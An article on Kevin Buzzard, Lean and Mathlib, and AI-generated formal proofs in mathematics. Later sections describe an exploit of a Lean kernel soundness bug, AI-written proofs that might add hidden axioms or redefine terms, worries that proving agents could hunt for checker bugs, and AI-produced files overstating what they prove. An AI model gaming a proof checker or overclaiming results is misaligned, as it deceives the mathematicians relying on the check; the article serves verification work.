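# Kevin Buzzard on Lean, formal proof and AI in mathematics

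## Who Kevin Buzzard is and how Lean checks a proof

Kevin Buzzard is a professor of pure mathematics at Imperial College London and one of the leading advocates of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. His field is algebraic number theory, particularly the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking equations in whole numbers to highly symmetric functions. He did his PhD at Cambridge under Richard Taylor, who helped Andrew Wiles repair the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2). Buzzard was a research student when Wiles announced that proof at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge in 1993. According to 凤凰网's *拥抱AI后，他是世界上最快乐的数学家* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Magazine profile, he went to the first of the three lectures, understood none of it, and left for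 a holiday in Ireland.

In 2017 Buzzard changed direction. He said in *Where is mathematics going?* (2025) that he had become "disillusioned with the way mathematics research was being done". He told Freiberger (2019), in *Pure maths in crisis?*, that his growing unease about the standard of proof in research papers was perhaps part of a "mathematical mid-life crisis".

Buzzard came to Lean partly by accident. Buzzard (2019) recounts in *The future of mathematics?* that he tried and failed to learn the programming language Haskell, that Imperial gave him a first-year course on proof to teach, and that in June 2017 he stumbled on a question about Coq, an older system for checking proofs (now called Rocq). He played with Coq for two weeks, then watched the stream of a talk at the Newton Institute by Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. Hales proposed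 a database of theorem statements, each written precisely enough for a computer to check. When someone in the audience asked which system he would use, Hales answered Lean, which Buzzard had never heard of.

### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which a person or an AI writes definitions, statements and proofs, and which checks every logical step. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, which released it as open-source software. The user first writes a statement, which Lean accepts if it is grammatical and every term in it is defined. False statements can also pass this check. The user then writes a proof, which Lean expands into a single object that uses only the axioms and basic rules of its logic. A small core program called the kernel checks whether this object proves the statement.

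Almost nobody writes proofs directly from the axioms. In *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, a 2022 podcast, Buzzard told Strogatz that expanding (x + y)² into x² + 2xy + y² takes about 20 lines that way. Formalizing mathematics would be impractical if a user needed more than one move for such a step. So users write in tactics, commands that run small programs to fill in the routine steps. They can write new tactics in Lean itself, which Buzzard considers part of its advantage over older systems. The kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a buggy tactic can make a good proof fail but cannot by itself get a bad one accepted. Most of the trust therefore rests on the kernel, which is small enough for a suspicious computer scientist to read.

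Lean on its own contains very little mathematics. It has the whole numbers and some basic facts about them, but not the real number line. The rest is in Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers write and review. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, dates Mathlib to 2017, when Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student, and Johannes Hölzl started it from parts of Lean's core library. Once a theorem is in Mathlib, anyone can cite it by name in a later proof instead of proving it again. In the Strogatz interview, Buzzard put the library at three-quarters of a million lines. By October 2026, according to Hales, it had 2.5 million lines, nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors.

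Formalization means rewriting mathematics in a language that a proof assistant can check. This is slow by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In autoformalization, an AI system reads a paper and writes the code, which the kernel checks in the same way as code written by a person. Hales judges that autoformalization became practical in 2026. His main example is Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which produced 13 million lines in 11 days.

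### Why 0 + n = n needs a proof

Many people first meet Lean through the Natural Number Game, which runs in a web browser. Buzzard wrote it for first-year students at Imperial; Buzzard and Eugster, who made the current version, credit Mohammad Pedramfar as co-author of the original. Each level is a theorem about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the player completes the level by proving it. The player starts with 0 and an operation called succ, for "successor", which gives the next number. So 1 is succ(0), and 2 is succ(succ(0)). Two rules define addition:

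- a + 0 = a, which the game calls `add_zero`
- a + succ(b) = succ(a + b), which it calls `add_succ`

Both rules act on the right-hand number. The second strips off one succ at a time, and the first finishes the job when only 0 remains. That makes n + 0 = n immediate, because it is the first rule. The mirror image, 0 + n = n, looks no harder, and for any particular number it is a short calculation:

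0 + 2 = 0 + succ(succ(0)) = succ(0 + succ(0)) = succ(succ(0 + 0)) = succ(succ(0)) = 2

But the theorem is about every n. The letter n is not written as 0 or as the successor of a number, so neither rule applies and the calculation cannot start. The player also cannot swap the two numbers, because they have not yet proved that a + b = b + a, and the usual proof relies on 0 + n = n.

The proof uses induction, which establishes a claim for all natural numbers by proving it for 0 and then proving that whenever it holds for a number d, it also holds for succ(d). Here the base case is 0 + 0 = 0, which is the first rule with a = 0. For the inductive step, the induction hypothesis is 0 + d = d, and the goal is 0 + succ(d) = succ(d). The second rule turns the left-hand side into succ(0 + d), and the hypothesis turns that into succ(d), which matches the right-hand side.

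In Lean, with the name `hd` for the induction hypothesis, the proof takes six lines after the statement. They are essentially the six in *Proving 1+1=2 and other advanced theorems* (2023), a blogger's walk through the game:

```
theorem zero_add (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with d hd
  rw [add_zero]
  rfl
  rw [add_succ]
  rw [hd]
  rfl
```

The `induction` line splits the goal into the two cases. `rw` is short for "rewrite", so `rw [add_zero]` replaces 0 + 0 with 0. `rfl`, for "reflexivity", closes a goal whose two sides are the same. The last three lines are the inductive step, in the same order as in the prose version. (The game keeps an older form of the `induction` line. In standard Lean 4 the user labels the cases `zero` and `succ`, a difference that one user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) calls confusing.)

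Lean builds one object for the kernel from these six lines. The object is the principle of induction applied to a proof that 0 + 0 = 0 and a function that takes any d together with a proof that 0 + d = d and returns a proof that 0 + succ(d) = succ(d). The kernel checks that each piece has the form the principle requires. A player who typed only `rfl` would get an error message. In ordinary Lean, a user can write `sorry` in place of a missing step and carry on, but Lean then flags the theorem as unfinished. Once the proof is complete, later levels can cite `zero_add` by name, much as researchers cite Mathlib.

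The game takes the axioms for the numbers as given, without explaining what numbers are made of. In *Kevin Buzzard*, from the logic podcast aboutlogic, Buzzard defends this by saying that mathematicians work the same way. The first-year analysis course he took gave him the axioms of the real numbers and built calculus on them within eight weeks. One of the hosts disagreed, saying that students do wonder what these objects are until their training makes them stop.

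### The Xena Project

Buzzard calls his effort to teach Lean to mathematicians, starting with undergraduates, the Xena Project. It began as a club and a blog, and he launched the blog on 21 September 2017. Shortly afterwards, he emailed the 250 students about to start mathematics at Imperial and told them to come to his Thursday evening meetings.

In *Using Lean with undergraduate mathematicians*, Buzzard (2019) admits how unprepared he was. The first question on his first problem sheet asked whether x² − 3x + 2 = 0 forces x to be 1. It does not, because x = 2 also works. To finish that answer in Lean, he had to prove, for real numbers, that 2² − 3 × 2 + 2 = 0 and that 2 is not 1, and he could do neither. People on the Lean users' chat forum told him "Ooh, that's hard" and recommended a tactic that nobody had yet written, and then 50 undergraduates turned up.

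Most of them soon drifted away. By Christmas he had about eight regulars, among them Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau, both of whom he later rated better at Lean than himself. The next summer went better. Imperial gave him £35,000, which paid for 20 students to do eight-week projects and for a researcher in mathematics education to observe his teaching. He recalls that some of the paid students barely appeared and that some unpaid ones came anyway. By September 2019 twelve Imperial undergraduates had code in Mathlib. The students' work included the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about square numbers and primes, and Sylow's theorems on finite groups, which Hughes formalized as part of his first-year project. Ramon Fernandez Mir formalized the definition of a scheme, the basic object of modern algebraic geometry, for his master's project.

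The individual projects were part of a plan to formalize the main results of every pure mathematics course in Imperial's undergraduate degree. Buzzard first imagined that the Xena Project's own files would hold these results, but Mathlib came to hold them instead. In 2020 the project's page listed many first-year pure courses as done or mostly done, along with most of second-year algebra but not analysis. In the later aboutlogic interview, Buzzard said that Lean had essentially an undergraduate degree in it, with a few gaps.

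Teaching a whole class with Lean was harder. Buzzard used it in his introductory proof course in autumn 2018. He said the students seemed to like watching him code live, but many could not get Lean to do anything themselves. He never finished converting the example sheets, and decided that the course had too many small topics to suit Lean. His record from those years is good evidence that keen undergraduates can formalize serious mathematics, but much weaker evidence about the other couple of hundred students in the class.

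He aims the blog at the same sort of people as the club. In a 2020 chat thread, Huisinga's *XenaProject blog posts*, Buzzard explained that he did not advertise his posts on the Lean experts' forum because they were for "a general mathematical audience". Experts read the blog anyway, and he congratulated Anthropic there, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), on finishing Fermat's Last Theorem before him. The Thursday meetings moved online during the pandemic. He has since run a week of live coding and group projects for about 30 undergraduates, and Lean users now give ten-minute talks at a monthly seminar, *London Learning Lean*.

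Buzzard started with undergraduates partly for personal reasons. Both his parents were teachers, he was already teaching the course on what a proof is, and he took seriously the number theorist Hendrik Lenstra's remark that you only learn something properly by teaching it. His January 2019 slides end with another reason, "Because the staff don't care!"

Buzzard's colleagues at Imperial wanted to know whether the software could tell them anything new, and in September 2019 he had to answer "Not yet". He offered two explanations for their indifference. One was taste, since the famous formal proofs concerned older results such as the four colour theorem, while researchers like high-level arguments about modern objects. The other was that mathematicians saw no need for formal proof because they already had a "system of elders", senior experts whose judgment settles what the field believes. Buzzard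 also acknowledged, in his abstract for *The Future of Mathematics?*, that the tools were not yet mature enough for high-level research. A student could state and solve a homework problem in Lean, but a number theorist often could not even state the theorem in question because Mathlib lacked the definitions. This probably deterred researchers more than apathy did, since they had little reason to learn to write proofs in Lean if they could not state their theorems in it.

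Public lectures became his main way of reaching those researchers. He spoke at Microsoft Research on 5 September 2019 and at a Carnegie Mellon meeting on formal methods in mathematics, held in Pittsburgh in early 2020. At the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians he gave a plenary lecture, *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, and wrote a companion paper for the proceedings, *What is the point of computers?* (2022). He gave a Simons Foundation lecture, *Where is mathematics going?*, on 24 September 2025.

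## Why he says published mathematics needs machine checking, and what a check proves

Buzzard's case for Lean begins with a complaint about the published record. Over his talks from 2019 to 2025 it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

- Published papers contain errors, and some of the errors are serious.
- Papers rely on results that appear nowhere in print and are only "known to the experts".
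- Some very long proofs depend on a few specialists who are growing old.
- Referees do not check every detail, and nobody asks them to.
- So an outsider often cannot tell from the literature whether a theorem has a complete proof, and mathematics is less reproducible than it claims to be.

Buzzard turns to computers because of the volume of new mathematics, though mathematicians could instead pay referees or refuse to cite unpublished work. In his 2025 slides, he pointed out that the daily email of new number theory papers runs to hundreds of pages, that papers of 100 or even 200 pages are not uncommon, and that referees work unpaid. He thinks the traditional ways of documenting mathematics are struggling to cope.

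### Errors, gaps and missing pages

Most of Buzzard's concrete examples come from a talk he gave in Pittsburgh in January 2020. He showed two papers from the *Annals of Mathematics* and said the experts now believe only one of them. As far as he knew, the journal had retracted neither. He also described a 2015 paper in *Inventiones*, another leading journal, that relies crucially on a false lemma. Study groups worked through the paper in 2016, and a short preprint pointing out the error appeared in 2019.

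Buzzard found one such case himself. In 1995, after the community had accepted the repaired proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT), he told Richard Taylor that the proof used work by Benedict Gross with a known hole in it. Gross's work involved two cohomology groups, identified by a standard map, and a family of operators acting on both. Gross assumed that applying an operator and then the map gives the same result as applying the map and then the operator. Buzzard learned that the theorem was safe when Taylor replied that he knew another argument that avoided Gross's work completely.

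Some of the gaps are large. In a 285-page paper, Buzzard's former student Toby Gee and three co-authors announced a major theorem about abelian surfaces, which are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. The paper cites three unpublished preprints, an unpublished German dissertation from 1990, and a paper whose main theorems were all later retracted. It also depends on four works that James Arthur cited in his 2013 book. When Buzzard asked about them, Arthur, by then in his seventies, said none was ready. Gee and his co-authors disclosed the problem on page 13. Buzzard had already seen another article cite their theorem without mentioning the missing pages, and he said he no longer knew whether he was supposed to believe it.

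Buzzard's main example of a proof that might be lost when its authors die is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Experts announced the proof in 1983, realised by 1994 that something was wrong, and considered the problem fixed in 2004 after a new paper of more than 1,000 pages. Six volumes of a planned 12-volume account of the proof had appeared by 2005, and the next two came out in 2018. Of the three people leading the project, one had died and the other two were in their seventies. In 2025 Buzzard said that mathematicians were still trying to write a coherent account of the proof, which is about 10,000 pages long.

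The dispute over the ABC conjecture is a different sort of failure, because the experts disagree in public. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a + b = c and the numbers share no factors, then c is rarely much larger than the product of the primes dividing a, b and c. A Kyoto journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's proof in 2021, although Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had argued in 2018 that one step has a gap that no small change can repair. Mochizuki rejects their objection. In the abstract for his 2025 lecture, Buzzard called it "farcical" that a reputable journal stands behind a proof that many mathematicians do not believe.

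Buzzard's favourite example of machine checking dates from 2017, when Sébastien Gouëzel was formalizing a 2013 paper in the proof assistant Isabelle and found an inequality the wrong way round. He and the original author found a new argument, and the computer checked all of it. Buzzard asked whether the new paper needed refereeing at all.

Many mathematicians know these stories and carry on with their work. Buzzard is more troubled by them, partly because of his view of what pure mathematics is for. In Pittsburgh he said there was a 99.9% chance that the p-adic Langlands philosophy, his own field, would never do anything useful for humanity. He reasoned that if his work was neither useful nor certain to be correct, it was "surely a waste of time". Someone who values mathematics for its ideas can accept the same facts about the literature and reject that inference.

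### The reply from expertise

The usual defence of the present system is that most errors can be repaired and that experts know what to trust. Buzzard's examples support this fairly well. Taylor had a way to avoid relying on Gross's work, Gouëzel's co-author soon had a new argument, and the simple-groups specialists found and filled the gap in their proof. Buzzard said that even an unpublished result that the abelian surfaces paper needed was probably true and provable.

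Buzzard does not claim that the famous theorems are false. In September 2019 he thought there was a small but "non-zero chance" that some of the field's major results rest on flawed work. He believed that no human, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but explained that mathematicians accept it because the proof is modular, so different people can vouch for different parts. In his 2025 slides he describes papers as "rarely" incorrect and "sometimes" incomplete. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that Fermat's Last Theorem was "not seriously in doubt" before Anthropic's AI formalized it.

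This makes his argument narrower than a title like *Pure Mathematics in Crisis* suggests. Striking cases collected by someone looking for them give little idea of how often papers go wrong, but they are much better evidence that outsiders cannot tell which ones have. In the abstract of that talk, given in Cambridge in January 2019, Buzzard asked whether unpublished work needs publishing at all, or whether the field should "just keep generating new experts instead". He was being sarcastic, but the field has kept going in much this way. Historians had told him that things have been like this for at least a century, and he asked in response whether that makes it OK.

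Some critics accept Buzzard's description of the problem but doubt his solution. Granville (2023), in *Proof in the time of machines*, calls the idea of mathematics as an immutable structure built from axioms an "undergraduate fantasy" in which professionals are complicit. But he also compares the values behind community checking and computer checking, and suggests that computer proofs could borrow strategies that have worked for people. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia, titled a set of slides *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied*. The slides present the Xena Project as a step towards mainstream acceptance of formal proof, and the title suggests a worry about mathematicians' freedom, which counting errors cannot resolve.

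The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan raised the most practical objections. Responding to the Pittsburgh talk on their blog in December 2020, they wrote that proofs "are not as important as discoveries". They also warned of two problems, both of which occurred in 2026: the checking software might have bugs, and a valid formal proof might prove the wrong thing. They expected that people could state P = NP or the Riemann hypothesis correctly, but that anything more complex "could be another story".

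By then the argument from expertise had a new problem, because it assumes that some expert has read the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, nearly all written by AI from a simple prompt.

### Four questions to ask of a Lean proof

Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, published on Xena on 12 November 2026, is a guide to assessing such claims, with OpenAI's release as its example. He told readers to check four things about any repository, particularly an AI-generated one: whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel.

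Matching the statement is the hard part, and the kernel cannot help with it. Buzzard gives a faulty attempt at FLT, equivalent to this one:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The definition is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers `ℕ` include 0. For example, if a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes the error.

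People would notice this particular mistake, since nobody can complete a proof of a false statement in a sound system. Mistakes that make a statement trivially true are more dangerous. If the author had typed `n < 0` in place of `3 ≤ n`, the statement would be true simply because no natural number is below 0, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`.

A Lean user can spot either slip in two lines of code, but modern research often needs far more. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which lacks the definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem whose ageing experts worried Buzzard in 2020. Its statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, in a file that imports more than 250,000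 lines. About 5,600 of these are crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

He considers the existence of Axiom's proof "by far the strongest evidence" that the statement is right. If a wrong definition left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and no proof could go through. But the proof would not expose a definition so loose that it let extra groups onto the list. So someone still has to read the 5,600 lines, though that is a far smaller job than reading 10,000 pages of argument.

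Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the OpenAI release (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that corollary an impressive achievement in itself, and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main theorems. His impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete. A reader who sees a paper and a Lean file side by side could easily assume that the file covers the main theorem. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. Buzzard stressed that people had not yet run the remaining tests on the others, and that he had no reason to expect those tests to fail.

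Compiling large AI projects takes a lot of computing power. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's FLT code, and he declined to say anything about the result until the company lent him a computer with 96 cores. He ran the code in a sandbox, since an AI-written program can in theory delete the user's files. Code can also stop compiling as Lean changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how an AI-written website used Buzzard's questions to check 26 of its own Lean files. Two no longer compiled under the current release of Lean. More worryingly, thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files prove, although all 26 files passed six different kernels once the two were repaired.

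Code that compiles may still prove something other than what its author claims. It might add an axiom, or change the meaning of a term deep inside a file that nobody reads. Lean's reference manual therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. It recommends checking these with a tool called comparator. A person writes a short file that contains only the intended statement and imports only trusted code. Comparator tests whether the theorem proved in the large project is exactly that statement, and passes the proof to the kernel. The reader has to inspect the short file and the definitions it uses, but can ignore the rest.

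### The kernel bug of July 2026

Comparator offers no protection if the kernel accepts a false proof, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted one. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number n and repeatedly replace it by n/2 when it is even and by 3n + 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) reports that on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which anything follows. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

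The bug concerned nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members, as 0 and succ build the natural numbers. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a node and a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the data did not use a parameter, the kernel dropped it at this stage without checking it, so a malformed term there could go undetected. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit this, because the front end checks the same terms, but Kumar's code sent the definition straight to the kernel.

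According to Lean's release note of 28 July, the exploit worked even when people used comparator. Kumar's Collatz proof also got past an older version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another language, through an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works as long as users keep both programs up to date, since the false proof relied on a different bug in each.

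Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was more critical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's kernel contains too much. In simpler logics, users can construct inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. Lean puts this machinery in the kernel, where a mistake can produce one. Paulson added that he knew of no independent checker that had caught a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported something close to such a case. An OpenAI researcher had used a specialised AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's point about design still stands, and work on simplifying the kernel has since begun.

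The larger change was to verify the checkers themselves. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced that Lean would come with four additional kernels. Claude, closely supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent. The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of `False`. This covers flaws in Lean's logic and programming mistakes in the kernel, but not bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore also made a Rust version, con-ron, which uses a different compiler.

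Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an AI agent that was told to prove a theorem look for a kernel bug instead, unless someone explicitly asked it to. Many people had worried that AI systems would do this.

### Two proofs that rested on the check

A Lean check adds little to anyone's confidence in a theorem like FLT, which experts already believed. It mattered more for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the company announced solutions, for a fluid under an external force, that blow up in finite time. A written proof and a Lean version came out together. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible" but have little doubt that the result is correct, largely because of the Lean version.

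Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, object that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no ordinary computer can solve. This is a serious objection to citing the Lean code as evidence that the written argument works. But if the Lean statement is the right one and the kernel is sound, the theorem is true even if the whole written proof is wrong.

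The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with no written version for referees to check or compare with the Lean code. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, his attempts to get readable text out of Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages, which he did not share.

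The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, going through Buzzard's four questions in order. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so nobody had to read thousands of lines of new definitions. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing just the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two tools, including comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers, including Lean's official kernel, con-leche and con-ron, then accepted the proof. They worked from an inert export, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

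The Riemann hypothesis is close to the best case for this procedure, because its statement is short and uses standard definitions. The simple-groups theorem would take longer to check. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks do not explain why the hypothesis is true. He also records that on the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in the traditional way. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

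## Building Mathlib and formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

When Buzzard took up Lean in 2017, proof assistants lacked many definitions that are standard in research papers, and he came to think mathematicians were themselves to blame.

He made the complaint in "Where is the fashionable mathematics?", an essay he posted on 9 February 2020. A commenter in karlicoss's Hacker News thread of the same name quoted its two main points. The first was that many mathematicians could not join the communities around proof assistants, because the systems were hard to learn and much of the documentation was written for computer scientists. The second was that those who did join risked finding little of the mathematics that their own departments taught and studied. Buzzard asked the communities what they were doing about it. Some commenters replied that the delay was natural, because fashionable mathematics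 depends on many earlier definitions that somebody has to write first.

At the 2022 Congress, Buzzard said that nobody could state current research in a system without smooth manifolds, vector bundles, class groups and the basic cohomology theories. No system had all of these in 2017, and he blamed mathematicians for taking so little interest, writing on his slide, "This is our fault".

### One shared library

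Two weeks after the essay, in a Zulip thread, Buzzard quoted the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk on the problems with earlier libraries. Some, such as Isabelle's archive, had many contributors but little organization, while others, such as the HOL Light library, were well organized but had few contributors. Wiedijk thought nobody had yet solved the "sociological puzzle" of getting both.

Mathlib is a single library, and additions to it are reviewed in public. A contributor submits a pull request, a proposed change that enters the library only when reviewers accept it. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso 2026) lists ten values that Buzzard and six colleagues drew from Mathlib's own. They include proving theorems in general form, avoiding duplication, and refusing bad code that somebody promises to fix later. Duplication is harmful in a formal library because, if two people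 define manifolds differently, a theorem about one version does not apply to the other until somebody proves that the two are equivalent.

Carneiro and Hölzl started Mathlib, and Buzzard does not lead it. In his Congress slides, he credits Kim Morrison with its huge category theory library, and Gouëzel, Kudryashov, Macbeth, Degenne and Ying with work on analysis and probability. He writes on one slide that Lean is not "Kevin Buzzard's project" and that Mathlib isn't either.

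Buzzard's main contribution was recruiting people and giving them ambitious targets. Undergraduates from his circle and elsewhere added linear maps, matrices and subgroups to Mathlib. In 2019 he, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized the definition of a perfectoid space, a geometric object that had helped Peter Scholze win a Fields Medal the year before. They proved almost nothing about these spaces. Buzzard wanted to see whether Lean could handle such a complicated definition, and he called the project a "publicity stunt". He thought it worked, because more mathematicians began to notice the field.

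In December 2020 Scholze asked the community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen about liquid vector spaces, part of their attempt to rebuild analysis on more algebraic foundations. Commelin led the resulting Liquid Tensor Experiment, with much help from Adam Topaz and Scholze, and Buzzard was one of many contributors. According to Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026), they finished on 14 July 2022, five days after Buzzard told the Congress they were close. Commelin simplified part of the argument along the way, and Scholze said the work taught him "what actually makes the proof work".

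### Two rings that are equal on paper

The formalization of schemes, which Buzzard and several undergraduates took on in 2018, shows why modern definitions were hard to write in Lean. A commutative ring is a collection of things, such as the whole numbers ℤ, that one can add, subtract and multiply by the usual rules. Alexander Grothendieck's construction turns any such ring R into a geometric space, Spec(R), on which the elements of R act as functions. For each f in R, the space has a patch where f is not zero. On that patch one can divide by f, so the functions there form a new ring, R[1/f], whose elements are fractions r/fⁿ.

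Showing that Spec(R) is a scheme requires proving that functions on different patches glue together into a single function whenever they agree on the overlaps. A textbook proof can cover the whole space first, then handle the smaller patch where f is not zero by replacing R with R[1/f]. The functions on the still smaller patch where g is also not zero then form the ring R[1/f][1/g], but the definition of Spec(R) gives that patch the ring R[1/(fg)]. Mathematicians write an equals sign between the two rings without further argument.

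Take R = ℤ, f = 2 and g = 3. Both rings then consist of the fractions whose denominators have no prime factors except 2 and 3. The usual construction makes each fraction from a pair, with a rule for when two pairs count as the same fraction:

- In ℤ[1/6], the fraction 5/6 comes from the pair (5, 6).
- In ℤ[1/2][1/3], it comes from the pair (5/2, 3), whose first entry is already a fraction.

The two rings are isomorphic, which means that their elements correspond one to one in a way that preserves addition and multiplication. They are still different objects in Lean, so a theorem about one is not automatically a theorem about the other. The first attempt got stuck because the gluing lemma was about one ring and the scheme required it for the other. Somebody could have carried every element and map across the isomorphism and checked that everything still agreed, but this would have been long,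 tedious work with no new mathematics.

The repair was to describe the ring by its properties and ignore how anyone had constructed it. Suppose φ is a map from R to a ring S that respects addition and multiplication. Then S counts as "R with f inverted" if:

- φ(f) has an inverse in S;
- every element of S equals φ(r)/φ(f)ⁿ for some r in R and some n;
- φ(r) = 0 only when fⁿr = 0 for some n.

With fg in place of f, both R[1/f][1/g] and R[1/(fg)] satisfy all three properties. If the gluing lemma assumes only these properties, it applies to both rings and nobody has to translate anything. Mathlib now has a general version of this description, called `IsLocalization`.

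### The reply from homotopy type theory

Supporters of homotopy type theory (HoTT), a rival foundation for mathematics, could say that their system was designed for this problem. Its univalence axiom makes isomorphic structures equal, so anything true of one is true of the other. In *Is HoTT the way to do mathematics?*, Buzzard acknowledged that such a system gives "for free" a step that needed a special tactic in Lean. He had already called the problem a "particularly nasty" pain point in *doing "all of pure mathematics" in type theory*, posted to the HoTT mailing list in May 2019, because mathematicians expect any standard property of a ring to hold for every isomorphic ring, even if they have never heard of the property.

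In the same thread, Bas Spitters argued that HoTT with classical logic seemed the most natural foundation for the mathematics in the *Annals*. Noah Snyder agreed that it had advantages, but objected that Buzzard was comparing a theory with a piece of software. He also thought the available HoTT software was well behind both Lean and ordinary Coq for everyday mathematics. A contributor to *Why did Voevodsky find existing proof assistants to be 'impractical'?* (2019) thought HoTT's real advantage was that a theorem proved once in constructive HoTT also holds inside many other mathematical universes, called higher toposes. This contributor cared more about that than about a practical system for ordinary mathematics.

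In *Is it time for a new proof assistant?*, Sterling (2025) accused Buzzard of crediting Lean with features that Rocq already had, and of making inaccurate statements about a supposed conflict between univalent foundations and classical mathematics. But he saw some truth in Buzzard's complaint that the HoTT community had put much of its energy into problems of logic. He also praised Lean's quick installation, its editor and especially Mathlib, and said that mainstream mathematicians had "overwhelmingly flocked to Lean".

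Buzzard may also have overrated the importance of the foundation at first. In 2019 he expected schemes to be painful in Isabelle, which uses a simpler type theory. Two years later Bordg, Paulson and Li formalized the definition of a scheme in Isabelle. Lean's larger advantage was that many mathematicians were adding to the same library.

### The grant for Fermat's Last Theorem

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem gave Buzzard a high-profile reason to add much more number theory to Mathlib. The project began in 2024 and is funded by the EPSRC, a British public research funder. Buzzard puts the grant at £1 million over five years, while *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) gives about £934,000.

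Buzzard explained on Xena that he had promised to reduce FLT to results of the 1980s, not to formalize a complete proof. Lean would check the later mathematics and take the older theorems as assumptions. He also promised to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib. His last promise, which he considered perhaps the most important, was a "dynamic document" that would let people explore the modern proof, which uses ideas that Chandrashekhar Khare, Richard Taylor and others developed after Wiles.

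### Eleven days in August

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized all of FLT, with no results left as assumptions. Buzzard, who was at a music festival in Wales with poor phone reception, missed the news at first. He saw an email about an "end-to-end" formalization from someone he had never heard of and assumed the sender was a crank.

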